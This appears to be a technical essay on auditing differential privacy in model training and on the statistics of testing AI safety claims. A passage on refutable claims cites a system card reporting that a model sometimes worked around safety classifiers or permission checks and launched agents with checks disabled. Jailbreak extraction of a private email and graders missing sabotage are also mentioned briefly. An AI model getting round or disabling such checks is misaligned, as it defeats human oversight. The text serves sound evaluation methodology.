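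Canaries from an earlier optimization method by Boglioni and colleagues reached 15% and took 96 to 120 hours to make, instead of 1.2. That much preparation can cancel the savings from training only once. But the advantage in detection did not carry over to an audit of private training, where the two kinds of canary performed about equally. *Detectability without Interference* acknowledges that one-run audits remain weaker than many-run audits, and leaves open whether better canaries can close the gap.

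### Tighter results from stronger assumptions

The theorem about correct guesses covers every algorithm with a given ε and δ, including unusual ones whose failures are concentrated in one run in 20. DP-SGD probably doesn't behave like that, and an auditor who is willing to assume it doesn't can draw much stronger conclusions from the same run.

One way is to replace the pair (ε, δ) with a curve. For each false positive rate, a trade-off curve gives the lowest false negative rate that any attack could achieve. Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, explain that a single pair of numbers loses information that the whole curve keeps. The version of differential privacy built on such curves is called f-DP. An important special case is Gaussian differential privacy, in which telling whether a record was present is at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves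 whose centers are μ standard deviations apart. The curve is then

false negative rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

The idealized algorithm with 100,000 canaries has this form, with μ = 1. Guessing about every canary gave 69% accuracy and a measured loss of only 0.8. If the auditor knows that the curve is Gaussian, 69% accuracy implies that μ is at least 0.99 after allowing for luck, which corresponds to ε = 4.3 at δ = 0.00001. The true value is 4.38, so the assumption recovers nearly all of the missing privacy loss from the same guesses.

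Assuming a Gaussian curve can also produce a badly wrong answer. Randomized response that reports the true answer 69% of the time gives the auditor the same accuracy, but its true ε is only 0.8. An auditor who made this assumption would report a lower bound of 4.3, more than five times the real value. Rejecting a particular curve is valid for any algorithm, but converting the rejected curve into a value of ε is safe only if the algorithm's real curve belongs to the same family.

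Saeed Mahloujifar, Luca Melis and Kamalika Chaudhuri developed a one-run audit based on trade-off curves. According to *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), the auditor arranges the canaries in sets of K, trains on one canary from each set and guesses which one it was. A random guess has only a 1 in K chance of being right, so each correct guess is stronger evidence than in a game with two options.

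Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use the canaries' scores directly instead of guessing which canaries were included. Guessing reduces each score to "included" or "excluded" and discards how high or low it was. They fit one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to those of the excluded ones, then calculate ε from the two curves. To allow for sampling error, they report the smallest ε from any pair of curves compatible with the scores at 95% confidence.

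They compared the three methods on DP-SGD with CIFAR-10, at a claimed ε of 8. They also planted three coding errors that made the real privacy loss larger than claimed.

| Implementation | True ε | Correct guesses | Trade-off curve | Gaussian scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for gradients half the actual maximum length | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
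| Each example used twice as often as stated | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit catches an error only if the measured loss exceeds 8. The method based on correct guesses caught none of the three errors, the trade-off method caught two, and the Gaussian method caught all three. The Gaussian method gave tighter bounds with 100 canaries than the other two methods gave with nearly 2,500.

The Gaussian method needs access to every training step, and its confidence guarantee holds only if its model of the scores is right. Agrawal and colleagues assume that an excluded canary's score is noise, and that an included canary's score is noise plus a fixed amount for each step that uses it. This requires the ordinary training data to contribute nothing in the canary's direction. They checked the score model against simulations and found a close match except in the extreme tails, where they had few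 scores to compare.

The assumption matters most in the tails, since δ = 0.00001 refers to events too rare to study with 5,000 canaries. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that the bell curve is off there by only about two parts in 100 million, far less than δ. But their calculation assumes the same model of the scores, so it can't test whether that model is wrong.

Unlike a weak canary or a poor attack, a wrong model of the scores can push the measured loss above the true one, so the auditor may conclude that a correct implementation breaks its guarantee. Assuming that the noise has the right shape also conflicts somewhat with the audit's purpose of finding faulty code. Agrawal and colleagues argue that common errors change the position and width of the bell curves but not their shape. The three errors they planted behave this way, but they did not plant one that changes the shape, such as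 a bug that leaves some of the model's parameters without noise.

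## Why does measured privacy loss fall short of the proven limit?

Suppose an audit measures a privacy loss of 0.3 and the proven limit is 4. The proof may be loose, and the true loss far below 4. The attack may be weak, in which case a better canary would reveal more. The auditor may see less of the training than the adversary in the proof can. Or the auditor may have run too few trials to support a higher figure. Several of these can be true at once.

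Whether the gap comes from loose proofs or weak attacks matters, because researchers have used it to justify weak guarantees. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) note in *Adversary Instantiation* that Carlini and colleagues had argued that a language model trained with ε = 100,000 might be safe in practice, although a limit that high rules out almost nothing. That argument is reasonable if the proofs are loose, but relying on it is dangerous if the attacks are weak.

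Nasr and colleagues first audited CIFAR-10 classifiers trained using DP-SGD with a proven limit of 4. The canary was an ordinary image, and the auditor could only query the finished model. Over 1,000 trials, the attack classified the image as present for 1.7% of the models trained with it and 0.2% of the models trained without it. Before allowing for sampling error, these rates imply a loss of ln(0.017/0.002), or 2.1. After allowing for it, the measured loss was 0.31. The small number of trials therefore explains much of the gap, but even with unlimited trials, the loss measured by this attack would have stayed well below 4.

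### Giving the auditor more power

The proof for DP-SGD assumes an adversary who sees the model after every training step, chooses the gradient that the canary contributes, and picks all the other training data. Few real attackers can do this. The proof makes this assumption because the only known way to analyze a deep network's training is to add up the leakage from each step.

In 2021 Nasr and colleagues gave their auditor several powers, one after another. The auditor measured a higher privacy loss with an image designed to disturb the model than with an ordinary one. Seeing the model after every training step then raised the measured loss only slightly. Redesigning the canary at each step raised it more, from 0.25 to 0.37 on a dataset of shopping records where the proven limit was 2. Inserting gradients directly gave a measured loss of 0.3 when the limit was 1, but the gap between measured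 loss and the limit widened at higher limits.

The last auditor also chose the rest of the dataset, and filled it with examples that the untrained model already labelled perfectly, which produce almost no gradient. The auditor set the learning rate to zero, which the proof permits, so the model never changed. This left almost nothing but the canary's gradient and the added noise, and the measured privacy loss rose to 3.6, against a proven limit of 4.

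Nobody would train a useful model this way, but the guarantee covers it. At the stated confidence, the true loss in this worst case is between 3.6 and 4, so the proven limit is close to the true loss. Proving a much lower limit would require assuming more about the data or the adversary.

### Near-tight audits on ordinary data

This left open whether DP-SGD leaks so much only on contrived datasets. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the 2021 auditor inserted gradients into training on real CIFAR-10 images, the measured loss was below 1, while the proven limit was 8. The study found that better statistics could close most of that gap.

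The audit's canary was a gradient with a single nonzero entry, where ordinary examples were unlikely to interfere. At every training step, the auditor scored one update with the canary and one without it. Training takes thousands of steps, so two runs produced enough scores for the audit. The auditor measured the privacy loss of a single step, then calculated what it implied for all the steps together.

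Nasr and colleagues converted the auditor's scores into a measured loss in several ways. The standard formula uses only ε and δ, while the alternatives use the trade-off curve that a correct implementation of DP-SGD should have, with either Clopper-Pearson limits or a Bayesian calculation. These are the results for one network on CIFAR-10.

| Proven limit | Standard formula | Trade-off curve, Clopper-Pearson | Trade-off curve, Bayesian |
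|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

The attacker has the same powers in every column, so the differences come from the statistics. The standard formula needs far more observations than the curve-based method to support a high ε. In a simpler test on a worst-case dataset, the formula needed 100 million observations to come close to the limit, while the curve-based method needed about 1,000.

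The higher figures hold only if the real curve has the assumed shape, and the Bayesian ones also depend on a prior distribution. Nasr and colleagues chose their thresholds using the same observations they counted, which they admit is technically invalid. Still, the results make it hard to argue that ordinary data gives much protection against an adversary who can insert gradients and watch every step. Such an adversary is realistic in federated learning, where many participants train a model together by exchanging updates.

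### When only the final model is released

Most developers don't release the intermediate models from training. To test this case, Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a canary image and 1,000 without it. The proven limit was 8, but the highest privacy loss they measured was about 1.6, and on a dataset of random pixels they measured no privacy loss. Either hiding the intermediate models protects people's privacy, or the attack was too weak to reveal the full loss.

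Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, made the attack stronger by changing the model's starting weights. The guarantee of DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, even ones an adversary chooses. They trained a model without privacy on similar data, then used it as the starting point for private training. Because this model already fit ordinary examples well, their gradients were smaller, which made the canary easier to detect. On handwritten digits, the average gradient size at the first step fell from 1.00 to 0.51. With a proven limit of 10, the measured loss rose from 3.41 to 6.48 on the digits and from 0.69 to 4.96 on CIFAR-10. An attacker could do something similar by publishing a model for others to fine-tune on private data.

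The higher figures depend on assuming a Gaussian trade-off curve. Each audit used only 100 models with the canary and 100 without, and with so few, the standard formula cannot give more than about 3.3. The experiments also used every training example at every step, whereas developers usually draw a small random batch for each step because using every example takes too much computation.

Random batches change how much the final model can reveal. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, explain this with a simplified case in which the loss function is linear, so that each example pushes the model in the same direction every time. Suppose training has T steps, each step uses the canary with probability q, and each step adds noise with standard deviation σ. In suitable units, the model's final position along the canary's direction is

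- with the canary: Binomial(T, q) + Normal(0, σ²T)
- without the canary: Normal(0, σ²T)

The binomial term counts how often training used the canary. If q = 1, the canary contributes equally to every step, so the final total gives an auditor as much evidence as the separate steps would. If q is small, an auditor who sees every step can look for the few that seem to contain the canary, while an auditor who sees only the final model gets a total that includes the noise from all the other steps.

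The value of ε for this linear case is exact, and Steinke and colleagues propose it as an estimate for real networks. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open language model from Google, on conversations, with a proven limit of ε = 8. In one setting the estimate was 6.0 and the audit measured a little over 2. If the estimate is right, hiding the steps explains the difference between 8 and 6. The remaining gap between 6 and the audit's result could come from a weak attack, too few trials or a real network that leaks less than a linear one.

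Actual privacy loss can exceed the estimate, as it does in artificial cases that its designers built. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, proves that no guarantee covering every loss function can give the final model a lower ε than the whole sequence of models. The proof constructs a loss function whose gradient adds each step's evidence about the canary to a running total stored in the model's parameters. The final model therefore leaks as much as the whole sequence.

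Lower limits exist for some restricted kinds of loss function, such as those that are smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with one lowest point), but the losses of deep networks generally don't qualify. Ordinary networks don't train with the notebook function either, so they may well leak less than the limit when the steps are hidden. Annamalai and De Cristofaro left open whether better attacks could reach the limit for realistic networks trained on random batches.

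### When the measured loss exceeds the limit

In the opposite case, the audit finds more leakage than the proof allows. Tramèr and colleagues exposed the coding error in Backpropagation Clipping this way, measuring a privacy loss of 2.8 against a claimed 0.21. *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) had reported 98.7% accuracy on handwritten digits with ε = 0.07, and Tramèr and colleagues calculated that the system beat the previous state of the art by a factor of 30.

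The code added too little noise because it divided by the batch size twice. Private training has to add noise in proportion to the most that any one example can change an update. The code averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 examples, so each example's signal was already divided by 4,096 when the code limited its size. The programmers also divided the limit by 4,096 when they calculated the noise, as if the averaging came after the limit was applied.

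A simple check of the updates' size would have caught this error. If each example can contribute at most s to an update, a batch of 4,096 examples can contribute at most 4,096 × s, but the faulty code produced larger updates. With the correct amount of noise, the model's accuracy fell significantly. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar mistakes in other private training code.

An audit whose estimate falls far below the true loss can still catch an error this large, but catching smaller errors requires a tighter audit. Nasr and colleagues tested this in 2023 by adding too little noise to a training step with a claimed ε of 1.27. Their method detected the violation when the true ε was 1.57, while older methods missed it even at 2.17.

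They also planted an error in which the code limited the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient. Every method detected the violation, but the older ones measured a loss below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained. The new method measured more than 35. Because it audits single steps, however, it is likely to miss a mistake in how the code selects each batch.

### A filter that removes the canaries

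If audits of DP-SGD often come close to its proven limit, developers who want less leakage can add more noise, which makes the model less accurate, or change the algorithm. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Saloni Modi and colleagues, August 2026) adds a filter to the algorithm. After each pass through the data, the filter scores every training example by the largest entry in its gradient and permanently drops the five highest-scoring examples in each class. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of a standard set of handwritten digits and 10% of CIFAR-10.

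Canaries tend to have large gradients, so the filter usually catches them early. The table shows the measured loss for several canaries, each with a proven limit of 10.

| Dataset and canary | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, blank image | 3.71 | 0 |
| Digits, wrong label | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Digits, image along the direction of least variation | 3.46 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, image along the direction of least variation | 2.93 | 0 |
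| CIFAR-10, wrong label | 0.47 | 0 |

With 1,000 models instead of 400, the result for the blank image fell from 4.01 to 0.09. Accuracy on the digits dropped by less than one percentage point. With the same limit, the filter did worse on shopping records, where accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1% and some audits still measured a loss above 1.

The losses measured without the filter are on the high side because Modi and colleagues chose the threshold on the same models they counted and assumed a Gaussian curve, as many earlier audits did. They used this method partly because it makes their own filter look as bad as possible. When they set aside half of the 1,000 models to choose the threshold and used the standard formula, the measured loss without the filter fell from 4.01 to 0.89. With 400 models it was 0.18. The filter still brought both to zero, but an auditor who used this stricter method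 with 400 models would have measured almost no leakage even without the filter.

The proven limit stays at 10 with the filter because adding a canary can change which other examples the filter removes. Suppose four examples have scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3. A filter that removes the top two leaves 5 and 3. If a canary with a score of 8 is added, the filter removes 9 and 8, leaving 7, 5 and 3. The canary is gone, but the two filtered datasets still differ by one record, the example with a score of 7.

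The old limit still holds because the proof for DP-SGD requires only that the two datasets differ by at most one record at each step. Filtering preserves this condition because each example's score depends only on the example itself and the privately trained model. If the filter compared examples with the dataset's average, one new record could change every score, and the filtered datasets might differ by many records.

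### Real protection or a blind spot?

Modi and colleagues say that either the filter lowers the true privacy loss or existing audits miss some of it. Some evidence suggests that the protection is real. The team tried to design images that would evade the filter and still leave a trace, but the filter removed even the most durable ones after an average of about 17 of the 100 passes. They also tested whether the canary left a trace through some other image, as the example with the scores suggests it might. They trained 1,000 models, half of them with the canary, and recorded the loss on every training image. No image gave a result as high as the canary had given without the filter.

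The filter protects unusual people by excluding their records. In one test, Modi and colleagues colored the digits so that one color was rare within each class. When 0.5% of a class had the rare color, the filter removed all of those images and only about 1% of the rest. When 25% had it, the filter removed 3% to 4% of the images with that color. A canary with the rare color also leaked more without the filter (1.145 against 0.043), so the filter was removing the records most at risk. But if a hospital trained a diagnostic model this way, the model might learn little about unusual patients.

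Attackers who could insert gradients and knew the filter's settings also defeated it. In one attack, they inserted 500 copies of a gradient just small enough for the filter to keep, and measured a loss of 27.26 with or without the filter. In another, they inserted 500 large gradients and 600 smaller ones that pointed in the opposite direction and cancelled them out. The filter removed the large ones and exposed the smaller ones, which raised the measured loss from 4.43 to 27.26. These losses can exceed the limit of 10 because they measure leakage from the whole group, while the limit applies to one record. The second attack shows that a filter can also increase leakage, although the team could not reproduce it with ordinary inputs.

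### Measured loss as a target

Modi and colleagues propose that designers try to lower the measured loss as well as the proven limit. In the results they cite, private training with a limit near 1 had reached only about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and exceeding 80% required a limit of about 8. The guarantee at 8 is weak, so a developer choosing between two algorithms with the same limit needs other evidence. Measured loss can also reflect real attackers' constraints, such as seeing only the final model. Almost all audits so far have targeted plain DP-SGD, so competition over measured loss would give auditors a reason to develop attacks on other algorithms. If those attacks kept failing, theorists would have a reason to look for a proof.

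In 2024 Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr argued that evaluations of privacy defenses are misleading. One of their cases was HAMP, a defense that hides a model's confidence in its answers, which many attacks rely on. Aerni and colleagues ran the model on 18 flipped or shifted versions of each image and recorded only whether it gave the right label. Modi and colleagues repeated this attack and detected 28.5% of the canaries included in training, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. HAMP had hidden the evidence that earlier attacks used, but the model had still memorized images.

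When Modi and colleagues used their filter without private training, the same attack detected only 0.95% of the canaries. This rate is far lower than with HAMP, but still more than nine times the false positive rate. Unlike HAMP, the filter can also be combined with DP-SGD and keep a proven limit, which would still protect each person if someone broke the filter.

This makes measured loss a reasonable way to choose between algorithms with the same proven limit, provided that auditors have tried to design attacks against each one. But it is a poor substitute for the limit. A designer can lower the measured loss by reducing the leakage, by removing anything that resembles the current canaries, or by training fewer models for the audit, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone.

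### Reading the two numbers together

The conclusions depend on how the measured loss compares with the proven limit.

| Result of the audit | What one can conclude |
|---|---|
| Measured loss above the limit | The proof or the code is wrong, unless the result is due to chance or an invalid statistical method. |
| Measured loss just below the limit | The proof is nearly as tight as it can be for an adversary with the auditor's powers. If the code is correct, better attacks can reveal little more. |
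| Measured loss far below the limit | If the code is correct, the true loss lies somewhere between the two. More trials, more access or a better attack may narrow the range. |
| Low measured loss and no proven limit | The attacks that the auditor tried revealed little. The true loss could be any higher value. |

A measured loss slightly above the limit may be due to chance rather than a bug in the code. When Annamalai and De Cristofaro fine-tuned only the last layer of a network, the highest losses measured in five audits were 1.37, 2.10 and 4.28, against limits of 1, 2 and 4. They attribute the excess to variation between runs, and the average losses were all below the limits. Choosing the highest of five results makes such an excess more likely, so an auditor who sees one should repeat the audit with new models.

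## What must a claim about unsafe behavior state before a test can refute it?

Tramèr and colleagues could refute the claim of ε = 0.21 for Backpropagation Clipping because it specified an algorithm and a number whose meaning differential privacy defines exactly. A claim like "this model is very unlikely to sabotage its users" is much less exact, which makes it harder to test. The table matches each part of a privacy audit with its nearest counterpart in a safety test.

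| Privacy audit | Safety test |
|---|---|
| Training algorithm | The model and the software around it |
| Canary | A test context, such as a prompt, conversation or task |
| Attack that guesses whether training used the canary | The attempt to provoke a failure, and the grader that decides whether one occurred |
| Privacy loss (ε) | Failure rate (p) |
| Proven limit on ε | No established counterpart |

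(An unsafe behavior that someone has deliberately trained into a test model resembles a canary more closely, because the tester knows it is there.)

Privacy loss, ε, compares a model's behavior with and without a given record in its training data. If a model completes Alice's medical note only because the wording is common, it does so equally often in both cases, and the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. A failure rate is an absolute level, so no comparison cancels out the background rate.

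Scoring is also less reliable in a safety test than in a privacy audit. A privacy auditor checks each guess against a recorded coin flip, but a safety grader has to judge whether an answer amounts to sabotage, and can be wrong. A poor attack only lowers the measured privacy loss, whereas a poor grader can invalidate a safety result in either direction, because missed failures make the upper limit on p too low and false alarms make the lower limit too high.

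### What to fix in advance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring. The guidance doesn't cover tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, but the same advice applies to them.

For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that during internal use the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Very rarely, it launched other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions that the company monitored. That is a report about past use. If someone shortens it to "the model almost never gets around its permission checks", no test can refute the result, because any failure could be one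 of the rare ones. A refutable version might fix these terms:

- **Model and software:** a named version of the model, in a named version of the coding tool, with the default instructions and settings
- **Population of contexts:** the tasks that the company's staff give the tool in October, drawn at random
- **Event:** the model carries out an action that a permission check has blocked, or turns off a check, without the user's approval
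- **Grader:** a named version of an automatic monitor reads every transcript, and two people check each flag against written rules
- **Unit:** one task, however many messages it takes
- **Threshold:** fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks
- **Confidence:** 95%
- **Stopping rule:** the tester runs 30,000 tasks and then stops, whatever the results

If we ignore failures that the monitor misses, everyone can now agree on what the results mean. If the model has no failures in 30,000 tasks, the upper limit on p is just under 1 in 10,000 and the test supports the claim. Seven or more failures refute the claim, because a model exactly at the threshold would produce that many less than 5% of the time. One to six failures neither support nor refute it.

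A failure rate can depend heavily on the unit counted. If an agent produces 200 completions during a task and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) chance of failing, it fails in about 2% of tasks. Published rates that use different units are therefore hard to compare. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, in less than 0.001% of interactions, early versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognize as disallowed. One interaction may contain many completions, so this rate can't be compared directly with 0.01% of completions, even though the number is more than ten times smaller.

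Two rates below the same threshold may also be far apart. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5's rate of under 0.01% as comparable to Claude Mythos 5's. The threshold alone can't show that the rates are comparable, since 9 in 100,000 and 1 in a million are both below it.

The stopping rule matters because extending a test gives the model extra chances to pass. Suppose the tester sees one failure in the first 30,000 tasks and continues to 47,440, where one failure in total would still support the claim. After a second failure, the tester continues to 62,960, where two failures would still support it. Each calculation is correct on its own at 95% confidence, but a model exactly at the threshold would pass at one of the three points about 9% of the time. If the developer publishes the terms before the test, outsiders can check that nobody changed them afterwards.

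### A population written as a program

The population is often the hardest term to write down. A tester can draw from a list of October's tasks, but many dangerous situations are too rare or too new to appear on such a list. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, present a programming language for writing a population as a program. Each run produces one random context, so anyone with the program can draw as many new ones as they need. Their program for testing whether a model knows when to brake in the rain works like this:

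1. Choose at random whether the road ahead has a barrier or is empty.
2. Set the weather to hard rain and have a driving simulator draw the view from the car.
3. Show the model the picture and ask whether the vehicle needs to stop.
4. Count the answer as correct if it is "yes" for a barrier or "no" for an empty road.
5. Repeat this 200 times and calculate Clopper-Pearson limits on the probability of a correct answer.

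Another of their programs asks whether a right turn is possible. The road is always clear, so the correct answer is always "yes". At 95% confidence, the probability that the model Qwen2-VL answers correctly is between 78% and 88% at noon in clear weather, and between 3% and 10% in hard rain. The range for rain comes from 12 correct answers out of 200, which is more than enough to refute a claim that the model is usually right about such turns in hard rain.

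Chaudhary and colleagues call these wrong answers unsafe, but each one means that the model advised against turning on a clear road, which is needless caution. A model that answered "yes" regardless of the picture would have scored 100%. The bounds are valid for the event that the program counts, but a reader who saw only the word "unsafe" would probably imagine a different event.

The result also applies only to the population in the program. In the braking test, the same model did better in hard rain (79% to 90%) than in clear weather (49% to 61%).

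Programs can generate whole conversations too. One starts from a collection of questions that ask for harmful information, with links between questions of similar meaning. It follows the links at random for three turns, and the conversation fails if any answer is harmful. In another version, the next question depends on whether the model refused the previous one, so the same rules may produce different questions for two models.

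A model's settings for choosing words can matter as much as the prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues used jailbreaks to try to extract a private email address from Qwen-3. With its default settings, the model kept the address private with a probability between 94% and 99%. When they bounded the probability over all the answers the model could give, the range was 52% to 76% on average.

The statistics require independent runs, so a program's tools must not store anything between runs or change during the test. If the grader is a language model, it has to start a new session each time. The guarantee does not cover the grader's accuracy. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on it, but treat better graders as a separate research problem.

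### When the grader makes mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags. Suppose a model fails in 1 in 100,000 conversations, and the grader flags 90% of failures and 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations. In 10 million conversations, the model fails about 100 times, and the grader flags about 90 of those failures along with about 1,000 harmless conversations. About 92% of the flags are false, and the flag rate is about 11 times the true failure rate.

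Real graders have this problem even when the event is much more common. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluated language models that check citations for errors. If 2% of citations are bad, about 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms.

A tester who knows both of the grader's error rates can correct for them. Let f be the flag rate, s the sensitivity and r the false positive rate. The flags consist of detected failures and false alarms, so

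f = s · p + r · (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (f − r) / (s − r)

The epidemiological statisticians Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. In the example, f is 10.9 per 100,000 and r is 10 per 100,000. The difference is 0.9 per 100,000, and dividing it by 0.9 gives the true rate of 1 per 100,000.

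For rare failures, this correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in r can cause a large error in the result. If the tester estimated r at 9 per 100,000, the corrected failure rate would be 2.1 per 100,000, about twice the true value. If the tester estimated r at 11 per 100,000, the corrected rate would be negative. Estimating r to within about 10% takes around 100 false alarms, so people have to read about a million harmless conversations.

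Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that allows for errors in the estimates of s and r. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relationship to test whether p is below a threshold α. It checks whether the flag rate is below r + (s − r)α, after lowering this cut-off to allow for uncertainty in the estimates and the sample. One illustration uses a threshold of 25% and 100 human-labelled conversations. With a failure rate near 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 100 conversations would almost certainly contain no failures and so give no estimate of s.

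It is more practical to have people read every flagged conversation, which in the example means about 1,090 conversations instead of a million. If the readers judge correctly, this removes the false alarms. The tester can then divide the 90 confirmed failures by the total number of conversations times the sensitivity, which again gives 1 in 100,000.

Reading the flags doesn't reveal the failures that the grader missed, and this matters most when there are no flags at all. Each trial has a probability of at least s · p of producing a flag. If n trials produce none, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/n on s · p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is

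3 / (n · s)

For a million trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.3 in a million if the grader catches 90% of failures, and 15 in a million if it catches 20%. If the grader can't detect any failures, the trials set no upper limit.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a case of this kind from their own company, which runs an agent that takes food and drink orders. The company's automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the transcripts. Since the check missed all 23, the upper limit on its sensitivity is about 13%. If the check were perfect, 100 clean conversations would limit the defect rate to 3%, but at 13% sensitivity the limit is 23%, and it would be higher if the true sensitivity were lower.

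In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that graded them wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But the company's software marked a conversation as failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so the notes had no effect on the result. A claim therefore needs to specify every step from the model's output to the final count, as well as which model does the grading.

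To estimate the grader's sensitivity s, a tester can give it 50 known failures. If it catches all of them, the lower limit on s is about 93% at 97.5% confidence. The tester can combine this with a 97.5% upper limit on the flag rate, much as a privacy auditor combines limits on true and false positives. A million trials without a flag then give an upper limit on p of 4 in a million, at 95% confidence overall.

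This works only if the known failures are about as easy to catch as the ones the model would produce. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample. But a random sample of 1,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of including a one-in-100,000 failure. Testers could collect failures from older models instead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a grader's error rates from one model on another assumes the grader is equally accurate on both. If the new model is better at hiding sabotage, the grader will probably miss more of it.

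### Many samples from few prompts

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 prompts, samples 10,000 answers to each and finds no failures. If all million answers were independent trials, the upper limit on p would be 3 in a million. But the model might always fail in 1% of contexts and never in the others. There is a 37% chance that all 100 prompts miss the bad contexts, in which case sampling more answers to them would reveal no failures. Unless the tester knows how failures are spread across contexts, the number of trials is the number of prompts, and the upper limit is 3%.

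If the claim is only about those 100 prompts, the limit of 3 in a million is correct. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are less certain because they also depend on which questions happened to be in the set.

Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Accounting for the correlation between questions on the same passage made the standard error about three times as large. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent questions, DROP provided only about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions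 would.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of answers per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 answers to each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is about 101, so a million answers are equivalent to about 9,900 independent trials.

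The software library *evalci* (2026) instead estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole groups of related answers from the results. This can't help if the test finds no failures, because every sample will also contain none. Standard corrections for related answers are also unreliable with few groups. According to *GYROval*, tests with 11 to 20 groups and a nominal error rate of 5% have a real error rate of 8% to 12%.

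To put an upper bound on the average failure rate, a tester should use a new context for each trial where possible. Repeated answers to one prompt are more useful for finding out whether that prompt can ever cause a failure.

### Testing many behaviors

Suppose a developer wants to make claims about 100 behaviors, and the model's failure rate is exactly at the threshold for every one. If a tester checks each at 95% confidence, about five will pass by luck, and if the developer publishes a list of the behaviors that passed, every entry will be wrong.

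With a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure rises from 3/n to 7.6/n, and all 100 limits hold together with at least 95% confidence. Reaching the same threshold therefore takes about two and a half times as many trials. If the behaviors can all occur in the same population, the same conversations can be used for all 100 tests.

*evalci* offers two less strict corrections for comparing many models, and both would also work here. Holm's method starts with the strongest result and relaxes the standard slightly after each success, but still limits the chance of any false result to 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false results among the successes. If a developer used it to certify behaviors, up to one in 20 certifications could be wrong on average. This may be acceptable for minor faults,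 but not for help with building weapons.

If the model has to pass every test, the developer can make the single claim that it meets all 100 thresholds without a correction for multiple testing. A model that exceeds even one threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But a good model can easily fail one of the 100 tests by chance.

Critics who test many claims also need to correct for multiple testing. If someone tests 100 true claims at 95% confidence and reports only the failures, up to five claims on average will appear false.

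## How rare a failure can direct sampling rule out?

The rule of three's upper limit of 3/n is less reassuring the more heavily people use the model. By mid-2025, users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, from the United Nations University. The total is probably higher now, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then, and *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (Free Press Journal, 2026) put its active users at 1.2 billion.

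Here each message is one trial, and we assume that the test messages come from the same population as the real ones. If users send N messages a day, a test of n messages with no failures still allows an average of up to 3N/n failures a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 750,000 |
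| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 7,500 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 75 |
| 7.5 billion | 1 in 2.5 billion | 1 |

The model may never fail at all, but a tester who has only these results can't rule out the numbers in the last column.

To show that failures happen less than once a day on average, a tester needs three days' worth of traffic without a failure. Showing that they happen less than once a year takes three years' worth, or about 2.7 trillion messages. By the same rule, a company whose model receives only 1,000 messages a day needs 3,000 trials without a failure to support the once-a-day claim.

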